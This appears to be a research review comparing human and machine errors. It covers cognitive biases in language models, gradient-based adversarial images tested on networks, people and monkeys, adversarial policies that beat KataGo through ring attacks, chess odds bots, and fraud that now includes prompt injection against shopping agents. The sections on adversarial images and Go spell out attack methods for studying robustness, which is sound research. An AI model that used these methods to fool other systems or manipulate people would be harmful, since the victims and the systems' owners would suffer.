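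### Whether the same errors have the same causes

People do not conclude from the Linda problem that humans can't think about probability. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that we should be equally cautious when judging language models by their mistakes. One of their examples is a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer two, although they know that it was Noah's ark, and early and smaller language models often did the same. The question is similar enough to a familiar one to prompt the familiar answer from both people and models.

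People and models can make the same error for different reasons. A model that says Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller might be judging by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman believed people do. It might also be giving the kind of answer that human raters preferred during training. Or it might be repeating what people have written about Linda and others like her, including their mistakes, whereas people don't learn this error by reading other people's wrong answers.

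*Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026), a review of 363 articles, nevertheless takes shared biases as one of several signs that human and artificial thinking work in comparable ways, through statistics, association and approximation. That description may be right, but it is broad enough to fit many different mechanisms, which would fail on different problems.

New problems can help distinguish between some of the explanations. If a model judges by resemblance, it should go wrong on a new character as readily as on Linda, as long as the description still suggests the wrong answer. If it has memorised the answer, it should be right about Linda, wrong about the new character, and err towards the published solution when someone reverses the puzzle. A model with a sound general method should get all of them right. The results from 2026 look most like a mixture of memory and general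 method, with the best reasoning models relying more on method. The forecasting experiment is the clearest case where models shared a human tendency and could not have looked up the answer, and the larger models showed little of that tendency.

Looking inside the models has not yet settled the matter. Huang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of the Llama and Qwen models, which consists of long lists of numbers computed as the models process a prompt. A simple statistical test on these numbers could identify, almost 98% of the time, whether the prompt had encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. Shifting the numbers away from the "encouraged" pattern cut biased answers by 26% to 32%, although doing this for biases of judgement lowered Qwen's scores on unrelated tests by up to 19 percentage points. So something inside the models does influence the bias. But the prompts explicitly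 instructed the models to trust or distrust the shortcut, and the pattern may largely reflect that instruction.

They also report that the patterns in the two models point in almost unrelated directions, with an average similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical. This result means little, because each model arranges its thousands of internal numbers in its own way, and two models doing exactly the same thing would probably also score close to zero. For now, it would be more informative and much cheaper to test several hundred people who had never seen Avena and colleagues' 20 problems. That could supply the missing human error rate and a list of the wrong answers people give.

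## Altered images shown to machines and to people

Researchers tried altered images on machines before they tried them on people, the reverse of what happened with the Linda problem and Wason's cards. In 2013 computer scientists showed that an image-recognition program could be made to mislabel a photograph by changes so slight that people saw nothing wrong. Most researchers assumed that such pictures had no effect on people, and for several years few tested that assumption.

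### Following the gradient

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and produces a probability for each label it can assign. A colour photograph 256 pixels square has 196,608 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The classifiers in these experiments are neural networks, which turn the numbers into probabilities through a long series of weighted sums and other simple steps. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how much a small increase in each number would raise or lower the probability of "cat". These rates of change make up the gradient. An attacker changes every number slightly in the direction that makes "cat" more probable, recalculates the gradient for the new picture, and repeats.

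Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, write this as a search for the altered picture $X_{adv}$ that minimises

$$-\log P(y_{target} \mid X_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X_{adv} - X\|_\infty = \epsilon.$$

The first expression is smallest when the network gives the target label the highest probability it can. The second keeps every number within $\epsilon$ levels of its value in the original picture $X$.

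Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them and they all push the score the same way. Suppose the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 196,608 numbers, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Moving each number by 2 levels in the direction of its weight raises the score by 2 × 0.001 × 196,608, or about 393. Moving each number by 2 levels in a random direction typically changes the score by less than 1, because nearly all the changes cancel out. This is why a network can classify an ordinary grainy picture correctly and still fail on a much fainter pattern that somebody has calculated. Real networks are not simple weighted sums, so the attacker has to keep recalculating the gradient. The attacker doesn't always need a copy of the target network, because pictures that fool one network often fool others with a different design or training data.

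A person who looks at a subtly altered photo of an elephant still sees an elephant, while a neural network may confidently label it a clock. Many researchers concluded that networks had matched human accuracy on ordinary photographs by relying on quite different cues. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes two theories of why networks make these errors. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks use patterns that happen to predict the right label but have little to do with what makes the object what it is. Nic Ford and colleagues argued that any classifier, human or machine, that sometimes errs on noisy pictures must also err on some pictures that have been altered only slightly. If so, such pictures exist for people too, though they aren't necessarily the same ones that fool networks.

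Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, so researchers who want to attack human vision have to design the altered image on a neural network and hope that it also fools people. People have therefore never faced an attack designed with as much knowledge of its target as the attacks that networks face.

Fooling someone with an altered image can mean influencing their answer or changing what they see. In a *forced choice*, participants must pick one of the answers on offer even if none seems right. A small shift in their choices shows that the alteration had some influence, but everyone can still plainly see an elephant. In a *confident misperception*, a person would look at the altered elephant and see a clock. The network's error is closer to a confident misperception, because the network gives "clock" a high probability when "elephant" is also on its list.

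### A sixteenth of a second

To give the alterations the best chance of working on people, Elsayed and colleagues designed each one to fool ten networks at once, added the model of the retina described earlier to those networks, and allowed changes of 32 levels, which are easy to see. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flickering patterns that cut off further processing. They responded by pressing one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

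Some pictures carried the same alteration turned upside down, to check that people's mistakes weren't simply due to degraded images. The upright alterations fooled two networks that hadn't been used to design them 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. Veerabadran and colleagues, reporting what appears to be the same experiment, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. On pictures of cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse with the upright alteration than with the flipped one.

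In another condition, neither of the two answers people could choose was correct. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the answer that the alteration favoured more than half the time, which a general loss of image quality cannot explain.

This is a shift in participants' forced choices between two options, made after seeing each image for about a sixteenth of a second. Some participants may really have seen a snake where there was a spider, but the results can't distinguish them from participants who saw a blur and guessed. People with unlimited time generally named the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Given time, human vision may correct itself through backward and sideways connections in the brain, which these networks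 lack. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to alterations that nobody knows how to design using such networks.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a machine's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers when shown some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. Some of the pictures were meaningless patterns that networks label with confidence, such as a golden blob that one network called a bagel. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. In eight experiments, each with about 200 people or more, most participants matched the machine more often than chance, including 88% of those who had to choose among 48 labels.

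In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and objected to that way of counting. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels will match the machine on one picture in 48 on average, so two matches out of 48 were enough to count as agreeing with it. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine. Of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels, none matched it on even half of the pictures. The table gives Dujmović and colleagues' figures for the average share of pictures on which people and the machine agreed.

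| Task | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight pictures resembling television static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | 73.5% | 50% |
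| Objects with misleading textures | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance everywhere, and Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were mostly picking up on colour and rough shape. For example, a network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is an easy guess if the other options are random. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", and chose similar-looking alternatives for nine other patterns too. Agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% for people given random alternatives and 25% expected by chance. People also matched the machine no better than chance on static-like pictures that the researchers generated themselves. Finally, the researchers took 20 pictures on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. With similar-looking alternatives, any two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a person and a network did so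 about 10% of the time.

Zhou and Firestone wrote that a cloud can look *like* a dog without looking *to be* a dog, and that a network that has to choose a label can't express the difference. They did not claim that anybody saw a bagel. This is a fair point about the wording of the network's answer, but it does less to explain the network's confidence. The network gave "volcano" more than 99% confidence even though its 1,000 labels included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", while people given those options were nearly guessing.

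The two groups also disagree about the faintest alterations. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could detect them, and blamed the limits of the eye more than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also fail on objects with changed colours or at odd angles, which are changes people easily see and ignore. Either way, these experiments measured educated guesses in a forced choice and found no misperception.

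### Changes of two levels

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the limit on viewing time and made the alterations smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked which copy was more cat-like in some blocks of trials and which was more truck-like in others, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy could not produce the result.

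When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels, people chose the copy that the alteration favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to design the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Someone who followed the alteration on 4 trials in 100 and guessed at random on the rest would also be expected to score 52%. To match the network, they would have to follow it on about 71. The effect on people grew with larger alterations, up to 16 levels, and appeared in every category the researchers tested.

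According to two of the researchers, in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), the participants usually thought they were choosing arbitrarily. The alterations shifted their forced choices, but they still saw the original object clearly. The result is of considerable scientific interest because it suggests that people and networks respond to some of the same faint regularities in photographs, but it is a very weak parallel to the machine's failure. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could alter photographs on a very large scale, for example to make a politician seem slightly more trustworthy, which might matter even at 52%. But they tested categories such as cats, trucks and sheep, and leave open whether the effect extends to trustworthiness.

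### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Some sensitivity to altered images could be present earlier in the brain's processing without showing up in behaviour. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, looked for it in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition system. They recorded from 21 sites, each an electrode that picks up a few neighbouring neurons. They could not compute a gradient for the monkey's brain, so they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to design alterations. Over six days, they showed the altered images to the monkey and used the new responses to improve the network.

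The researchers measured the size of an alteration by squaring the change to each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. On this scale, turning one pixel from black to white has a size of 1.73. Alterations of size 1 changed the activity of the sites, although people asked to tell such pictures from the originals were right only 51% of the time (guessing gives 50%). At size 10, altered pictures from a category that a site normally responded to weakly produced 310 spikes a second on average, compared with 216 for the category it normally responded to most strongly.

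The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of networks trained on altered pictures to make them resistant. The second difference may be larger than measured, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect stand-in.

This experiment could not show a shifted choice or a misperception, because the monkey only had to look at the screen. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, pointed out that a system can be robust even when its parts are not. If the brain identifies a dog from the joint activity of many neurons, disturbing a few of them need not change what the animal sees. That seems right, and it fits one of the explanations Guo and colleagues offered for their result. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level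 neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, have since repeated the result in three monkeys with much finer control, raising one site's activity while leaving its neighbours nearly unchanged. They also did not report what the monkeys saw.

### Alterations designed on resistant networks

If resistant networks resemble the monkey's neurons in this way, alterations designed on them might work on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). People saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. With alterations of size 30, about 90% of their answers named the wrong animal. When the researchers designed the alterations to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds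 made little difference. Alterations of the same size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect.

This experiment comes closest of all to changing what people see. Participants still had to choose from a fixed list, and nobody asked them how sure they were, but guessing is unlikely to explain a 60% rate with nine options.

It is less clear that anyone made a mistake here. An alteration of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes every pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255, roughly ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues used. Guo and colleagues had noted that an alteration above size 20 can fool people trivially, by pasting in a picture of the target. Blending in real photographs of the target animal had no effect at size 30, so the alterations made with the resistant network were a much more efficient way to draw, say, a dog. But if a picture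 now looks like a dog to most people who see it, "dog" may be the right answer. The machine's errors are striking because the picture has not changed in any way that matters to us. Even here, it took alterations about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the resistant networks.

### Measuring whether people and machines err on the same images

Adversarial images show how badly a system can fail when someone is trying to fool it. To compare mistakes more generally, researchers give people and machines the same difficult pictures, such as blurred photographs or silhouettes, and check whether they get the same ones wrong. Counting how often they agree is misleading, because two observers who are each right 96% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on about 92% of pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated.

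Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If the two observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors are independent, the expected share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong is

$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If the share actually observed is $c_{obs}$, their *error consistency* is

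$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

A κ (kappa) of 0 means two observers share no more errors than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. A negative value means one tends to succeed where the other fails.

In the silhouette experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people were right 75% of the time on average and networks 54%. If one person and one network with those scores classified the same 100 silhouettes, by chance they would both be right on 40.5 and both wrong on 11.5, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.52. If they were actually both right on 46 and both wrong on 17, $c_{obs}$ would be 0.63 and κ would be 0.11/0.48, or about 0.23.

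The highest κ this pair could reach is 0.56 rather than 1, and that would happen only if the network failed on all 25 images the person failed on and on 21 others. The measure also counts two wrong answers as agreement, even if one observer said "chair" and the other "bear".

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard networks with people. κ between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People were fairly consistent with each other, and the networks were even more so. A second network used to check the first is therefore likely to miss many of the same things, as with the language models that shared errors on questions about AI safety.

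More recent models do better. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced a set of distorted pictures for testing models trained on huge web collections. It reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people, and calls the remaining differences "still quite large". These pictures differ from the ones used in 2020, so the rise from near zero may partly reflect the choice of pictures.

People also disagree with each other, so a model's κ against people should be compared with the κ between people. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), an experiment on how vision models group shapes, the average κ between two people was only 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model that scores 0.45 against people might therefore be almost as human-like as another person, or much less so, depending on how consistent people are on those particular pictures. Some models in the experiment were about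 as consistent with the panel of ten people as the panel's most typical members were. According to the paper, κ and accuracy can also vary independently, so a model can improve at a task without becoming more like people in which cases it gets wrong.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped 65 kinds and degrees of distortion by how much they hurt human accuracy. In the hardest group, people were only guessing and their agreement with each other collapsed, so a machine's low score there is not evidence of how human its vision is. On the moderate and hard distortions, models trained on pictures and text together were the most consistently human-like, but no model came near to matching people as consistently as people matched each other. When Xu and colleagues compared which wrong labels were given, however, several models came close to the human level on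 the moderate distortions.

The results for chart reading are less favourable. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that, on six tests of chart reading, every model's errors resembled people's far less than the errors of different groups of people resembled each other. The models included GPT-4V, which dates from 2023.

So the gap in everyday errors has probably narrowed since 2020, and the best models may have closed it on some tasks. The gap on adversarial images may not have narrowed, because a model could share all of people's difficulties with accidental distortions such as blur and noise and still fail on a pattern that someone has calculated from its gradient.

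A narrower gap also means that a person checking a machine's work misses more of its mistakes. With the accuracies in the silhouette example, the number of pictures in 100 that both get wrong is 11 or 12 at a κ of 0, 17 at 0.23, and 25 at 0.56, which is every picture the person gets wrong.

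## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The networks in the image experiments were at best about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs. A system far better than any person might not have such weaknesses, and the board game Go is a good way to test this. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016, and later programs are even stronger.

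In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the whole group.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that uses the network to look ahead. It plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and Wang and colleagues estimated that searching 128 was enough to make it stronger than any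 human.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in much the same way, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network and see the output, but it could not read the numbers inside. Because the adversary would learn little from losing every game, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

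The first weakness the adversary found depended on the scoring rules. The adversary secured one corner, left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Under the strict scoring rules for computer play, the hopeless stones kept the area from counting as KataGo's territory. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way when KataGo played without search. Some Go players objected that two people would have agreed KataGo had won. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

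Training against the patched program produced a much more serious attack. The adversary makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. Then it slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Typically, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses about one move before the capture, when it can no longer save the stones. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

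The published win rates rose as the work went on. The first version of the paper, from November 2022, contained only the passing trick. The second added the ring attack, and the third used a stronger adversary, trained against a KataGo that searched more deeply. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a plain-language summary by Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), reports that an adversary trained with 8% as much computing power as KataGo, probably an earlier stage of the same training, won 94% of games, and that one trained with 14% won 96%. In the final version of the paper, the adversary wins 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo and 97.3% against the unpatched one, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move.

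More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also had KataGo search a billion positions from each of five board positions it could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats every human professional, but the adversary itself plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server over a month and reached only a beginner's rank.

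### Other programs and wins by hand

The same adversary, with no further training, won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than people. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. Tony Wang pointed out in a comment on the 2023 blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that anyone who won 3.5% of games against the top-rated human would rank among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary also used KataGo's network to predict every reply, even though it was playing against different programs.

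Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring attack without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that had no connection with the team and was the strongest available on the server. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, which are placed on the board before play begins. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero when it searched 4,096 positions a move.

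Pelrine is a strong Go player. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about the level of an international master in chess, well below a top professional, and says ordinary readers probably could not repeat his wins. A person using the attack still has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, without triggering a defence from the program too soon. The weak player that reliably beats KataGo is a program trained over an enormous number of games against it.

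### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu offered an explanation in the comments on the same post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board exchanges information only with the points next to it. Information from the far side of a group has to pass from point to point through dozens of layers. Wu thinks the network learned to count liberties by passing a running total along the stones, with each stone adding its own liberties.

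In the diagram, X has a ring of 20 stones around a group of O stones, and O surrounds the ring. Dots are empty points.

```
O O O O . O O O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
O O O O . O O O O
```

The ring has two liberties, the gaps at the top and bottom. (The two dots in the middle touch only O stones.) If X plays elsewhere, O needs just two moves to capture all 20 stones. Now follow the totals that reach the X in the top left corner:

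- After 10 steps, one liberty has arrived from the right and one from below. The count is 2, which is correct.
- After 20 steps, each total has gone all the way round, so 2 arrive from each side and the count is 4.
- After 40 steps, each total has gone round twice and the count is 8.

A group with eight liberties usually doesn't need to be defended right away. If you replace the X in the top right corner with an O, the remaining 19 stones form a chain with two ends. Each liberty can then reach the top left corner by only one route, and the count stays at 2 no matter how many steps there are. So the method works for any group that doesn't loop back on itself. To make it work for rings, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

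Wu estimated that large rings of this kind, in which the group isn't already safe for some other reason, arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case occurs only every few years and makes the Go news. KataGo's training games would therefore have done little to teach it the harder method. Self-play makes this worse, because an opponent with the same blind spot won't exploit the mistake.

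Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this hypothesis was right in outline, even if the details were wrong. The best evidence for it is that KataGo usually stops misjudging a position when someone edits it to break the ring and leaves the rest of the tactical situation alone. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly. None of this shows that the network literally adds up liberties in the way he described.

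Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the convolution part of the explanation. They trained a Go program built on a transformer, a design in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans, but a retrained ring attack beat it in 78% of games. Neighbour-to-neighbour messages therefore can't be the whole cause. The rarity of rings could still be the whole cause, since a transformer that seldom sees one also gains little from learning the harder method. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea how such a test would turn out.

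### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary was losing every game to a version of KataGo that searched 1,600 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues continued this work, aiming for a program that never makes a game-losing blunder a person would avoid, and that nobody can learn to beat with few resources. They tested newer versions of KataGo and the transformer. They also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training the program against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the program. The table gives results from both papers.

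| Go program | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Original ring attack | 1,600 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
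| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did increase the computation needed to find attacks, and some new attacks failed against deeper search. One adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website, shows the same tendency for the December 2023 KataGo, where the adversary's win rate falls from 65% to 27% when the program searches 65,536 positions a move.

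But each defence worked mainly against the attacks used to train it. A person hardly notices the differences between successive rings and can defend against all of them in the same way. The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids that. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move.

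Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually give a defender enough examples, and that training against many different opponents might also help. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries, or a similar test of more recent versions of KataGo, so it is unclear whether the current version still has the weakness.

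### Whether a champion could lose this way

Human champions also make mistakes at Go and lose games, but no known trick lets a weak player beat them nearly every time. If there were one, "people make mistakes too" would be a good reply here. However, nobody has been able to search for such a trick in the way that Wang and colleagues searched for one against KataGo.

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the post's author compared Pelrine's wins to ordinary preparation. If a computer finds a flaw in an opening that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen likes, and you use it to beat him, you have still beaten Carlsen. A commenter asked whether it would still be you winning if you had queried a perfect simulator of Carlsen millions of times, as the adversary did with KataGo, until you found something that beat him.

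The author thought it would, as long as you learned a general idea from the machine and then had to apply it yourself. The author also doubted that the simulator would reveal anything a weak player could use, because exploiting any pattern in Carlsen's play would probably take another top grandmaster. This intuition is plausible, but nobody can run the experiment that would test it.

Novices easily beat the adversary, which shows that people don't share KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. But this is weak evidence that people have no similar weaknesses, because the adversary had trained to beat KataGo. Its win rate fell from 97% against KataGo to 6% or less against even similar programs. An adversary trained against people from the start might have found a different weakness.

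One possible reason for the gap between KataGo and a champion is that people learn during a game and between games. The bot that lost to Pelrine 14 times had the same network in the last game as in the first. A champion who lost a large ring of stones would watch for rings from then on, so the trick would work once or twice instead of every time. But learning doesn't explain why the trick worked on KataGo the first time.

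The other difference is that an attacker can search a frozen copy of KataGo for weaknesses, which nobody can do with a person. The ring attack took computation equivalent to about six years on a single V100 graphics processor. A champion who played one game an hour, day and night, would need 114 years to play a million games, and their play would change over that time. An attacker with a copy can also test how the program would play in positions that never come up in a game. Before 2022, KataGo's record looked nearly as good as a champion's. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness.

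Attempts to repair KataGo help to separate these explanations. If the only problem were that its network stays fixed, retraining it after each attack should have made it about as safe as a person who learns from a loss. It did not, because the network learned too little from each example. A novice can learn to defend against rings in general from a short explanation, while KataGo trained on a great many ring positions and then lost to a slightly different ring. So people have an advantage in how they learn as well as in being impossible to copy. How much of the gap each advantage explains is unknown, because testing it would require resetting a champion's memory after every game.

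Anyone deciding whether to rely on a program has little reason to care that the comparison is unfair to the machine. An attacker who can download the program, or one similar enough, can practise on a frozen copy and then use the resulting attack against everyone who runs it. An attacker targeting a person, or a system that its owner is watching, has to practise on the live target and may be noticed.

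### Chess without a queen

Nobody can copy Carlsen, but people have built rough imitations of strong chess players by training networks on moves from human games. Several developers outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have used such imitations to adapt that open-source chess program into bots that start without some of their pieces and still beat strong players. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a computer chess forum discussion, Kaufman (2025) explains that the developers tune these bots against a program that simulates a human master or grandmaster. They also test new networks mainly by playing them against human-like ones, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

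An ordinary chess program looks for the move that holds up best against perfect replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so it has little basis for choosing. The odds bots instead choose moves that a human is likely to answer badly. Lichess, the website where people play them, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is safe against anyone, but you win more against someone who favours rock by playing paper. An opponent who notices that you are doing this can then beat you.

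LeelaQueenOdds starts without its queen, the most powerful piece. According to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a player in 2025 needed a rating of about 2350, close to an international master's, to score more than half against it in games of about five minutes a side. At one minute a side, with no time added per move, only the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had scored as much as 40%. The writer Gwern's *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory* lists a 2026 comment by Järviniemi on the "adversarialness" of playing LeelaQueenOdds, alongside Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with altered images. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* describes playing a related bot as something that "feels like playing chess while tired".

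In the most careful test, held at a club in Jerusalem in November 2025, 19 players competed for prize money with 90 minutes each. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which the bot started without a rook. The bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, against players with an average rating of 2166. Few of the losing players made an obvious blunder. The bot kept the position so complicated that they eventually missed something, often a tactic that a master would usually find with enough time. A chess program later scored the accuracy of the humans' moves. Every human who won scored at least 97%, while some who lost scored 90% to 92%.

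These are exploitable mistakes by skilled people, and the developers learned to trigger them partly by practising on imitations of people. But the mistakes are much less extreme than KataGo's, and more thinking time helps people a great deal. In games of about three minutes a side, the bot played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, winning 39 games, drawing 11 and losing 9. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at the slower Jerusalem pace an international master would score evenly against it. KataGo, by contrast, lost most of its games even when it searched for the equivalent of an hour a move.

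The chess bots also start from a worse position and win by calculating better than their opponents, whereas the Go adversary calculates worse than nearly everyone and wins by exploiting one large blind spot in its opponent. Strong players can work out for themselves how to beat the chess bots. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), the international master Kacper Drozdowski convincingly beats a bot that starts without its knights, although he had failed against one that gave up its queen in return for a knight.

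This is only limited evidence that champions have no blind spot like KataGo's. The developers practised on rough imitations of strong players in general, not an exact copy of one player. They also wanted a bot that could overcome a handicap, rather than a simple trick that a beginner could memorise. A closer test would train a deliberately weak chess program against the best available imitation of a single grandmaster, then check whether anything it found also worked on the grandmaster.

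## Fraud against people and against AI agents

Swindlers make money by exploiting people's mistakes. They can try the same trick on millions of people, though they can't practise on a frozen copy of a person, as attackers did with a frozen copy of KataGo. As AI agents begin to shop, sell and pay for things for their owners, swindlers can try to deceive the agents too, including with prompt injection, which has no exact human equivalent.

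### Reported losses and the missing denominator

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC reported losses of $12.5 billion for 2024. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of almost $21 billion. Fraud accounted for about 453,000 of those complaints and more than $17.7 billion of the losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The two agencies' data overlap, according to AARP, an organisation for Americans over 50, so their totals should not be added together.

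The average loss is about $39,000 per fraud complaint to the FBI and $5,300 per report to the FTC. The FTC average is lower partly because many people who contact the agency have lost nothing. In 2024, only 38% of those who contacted it said they had lost money.

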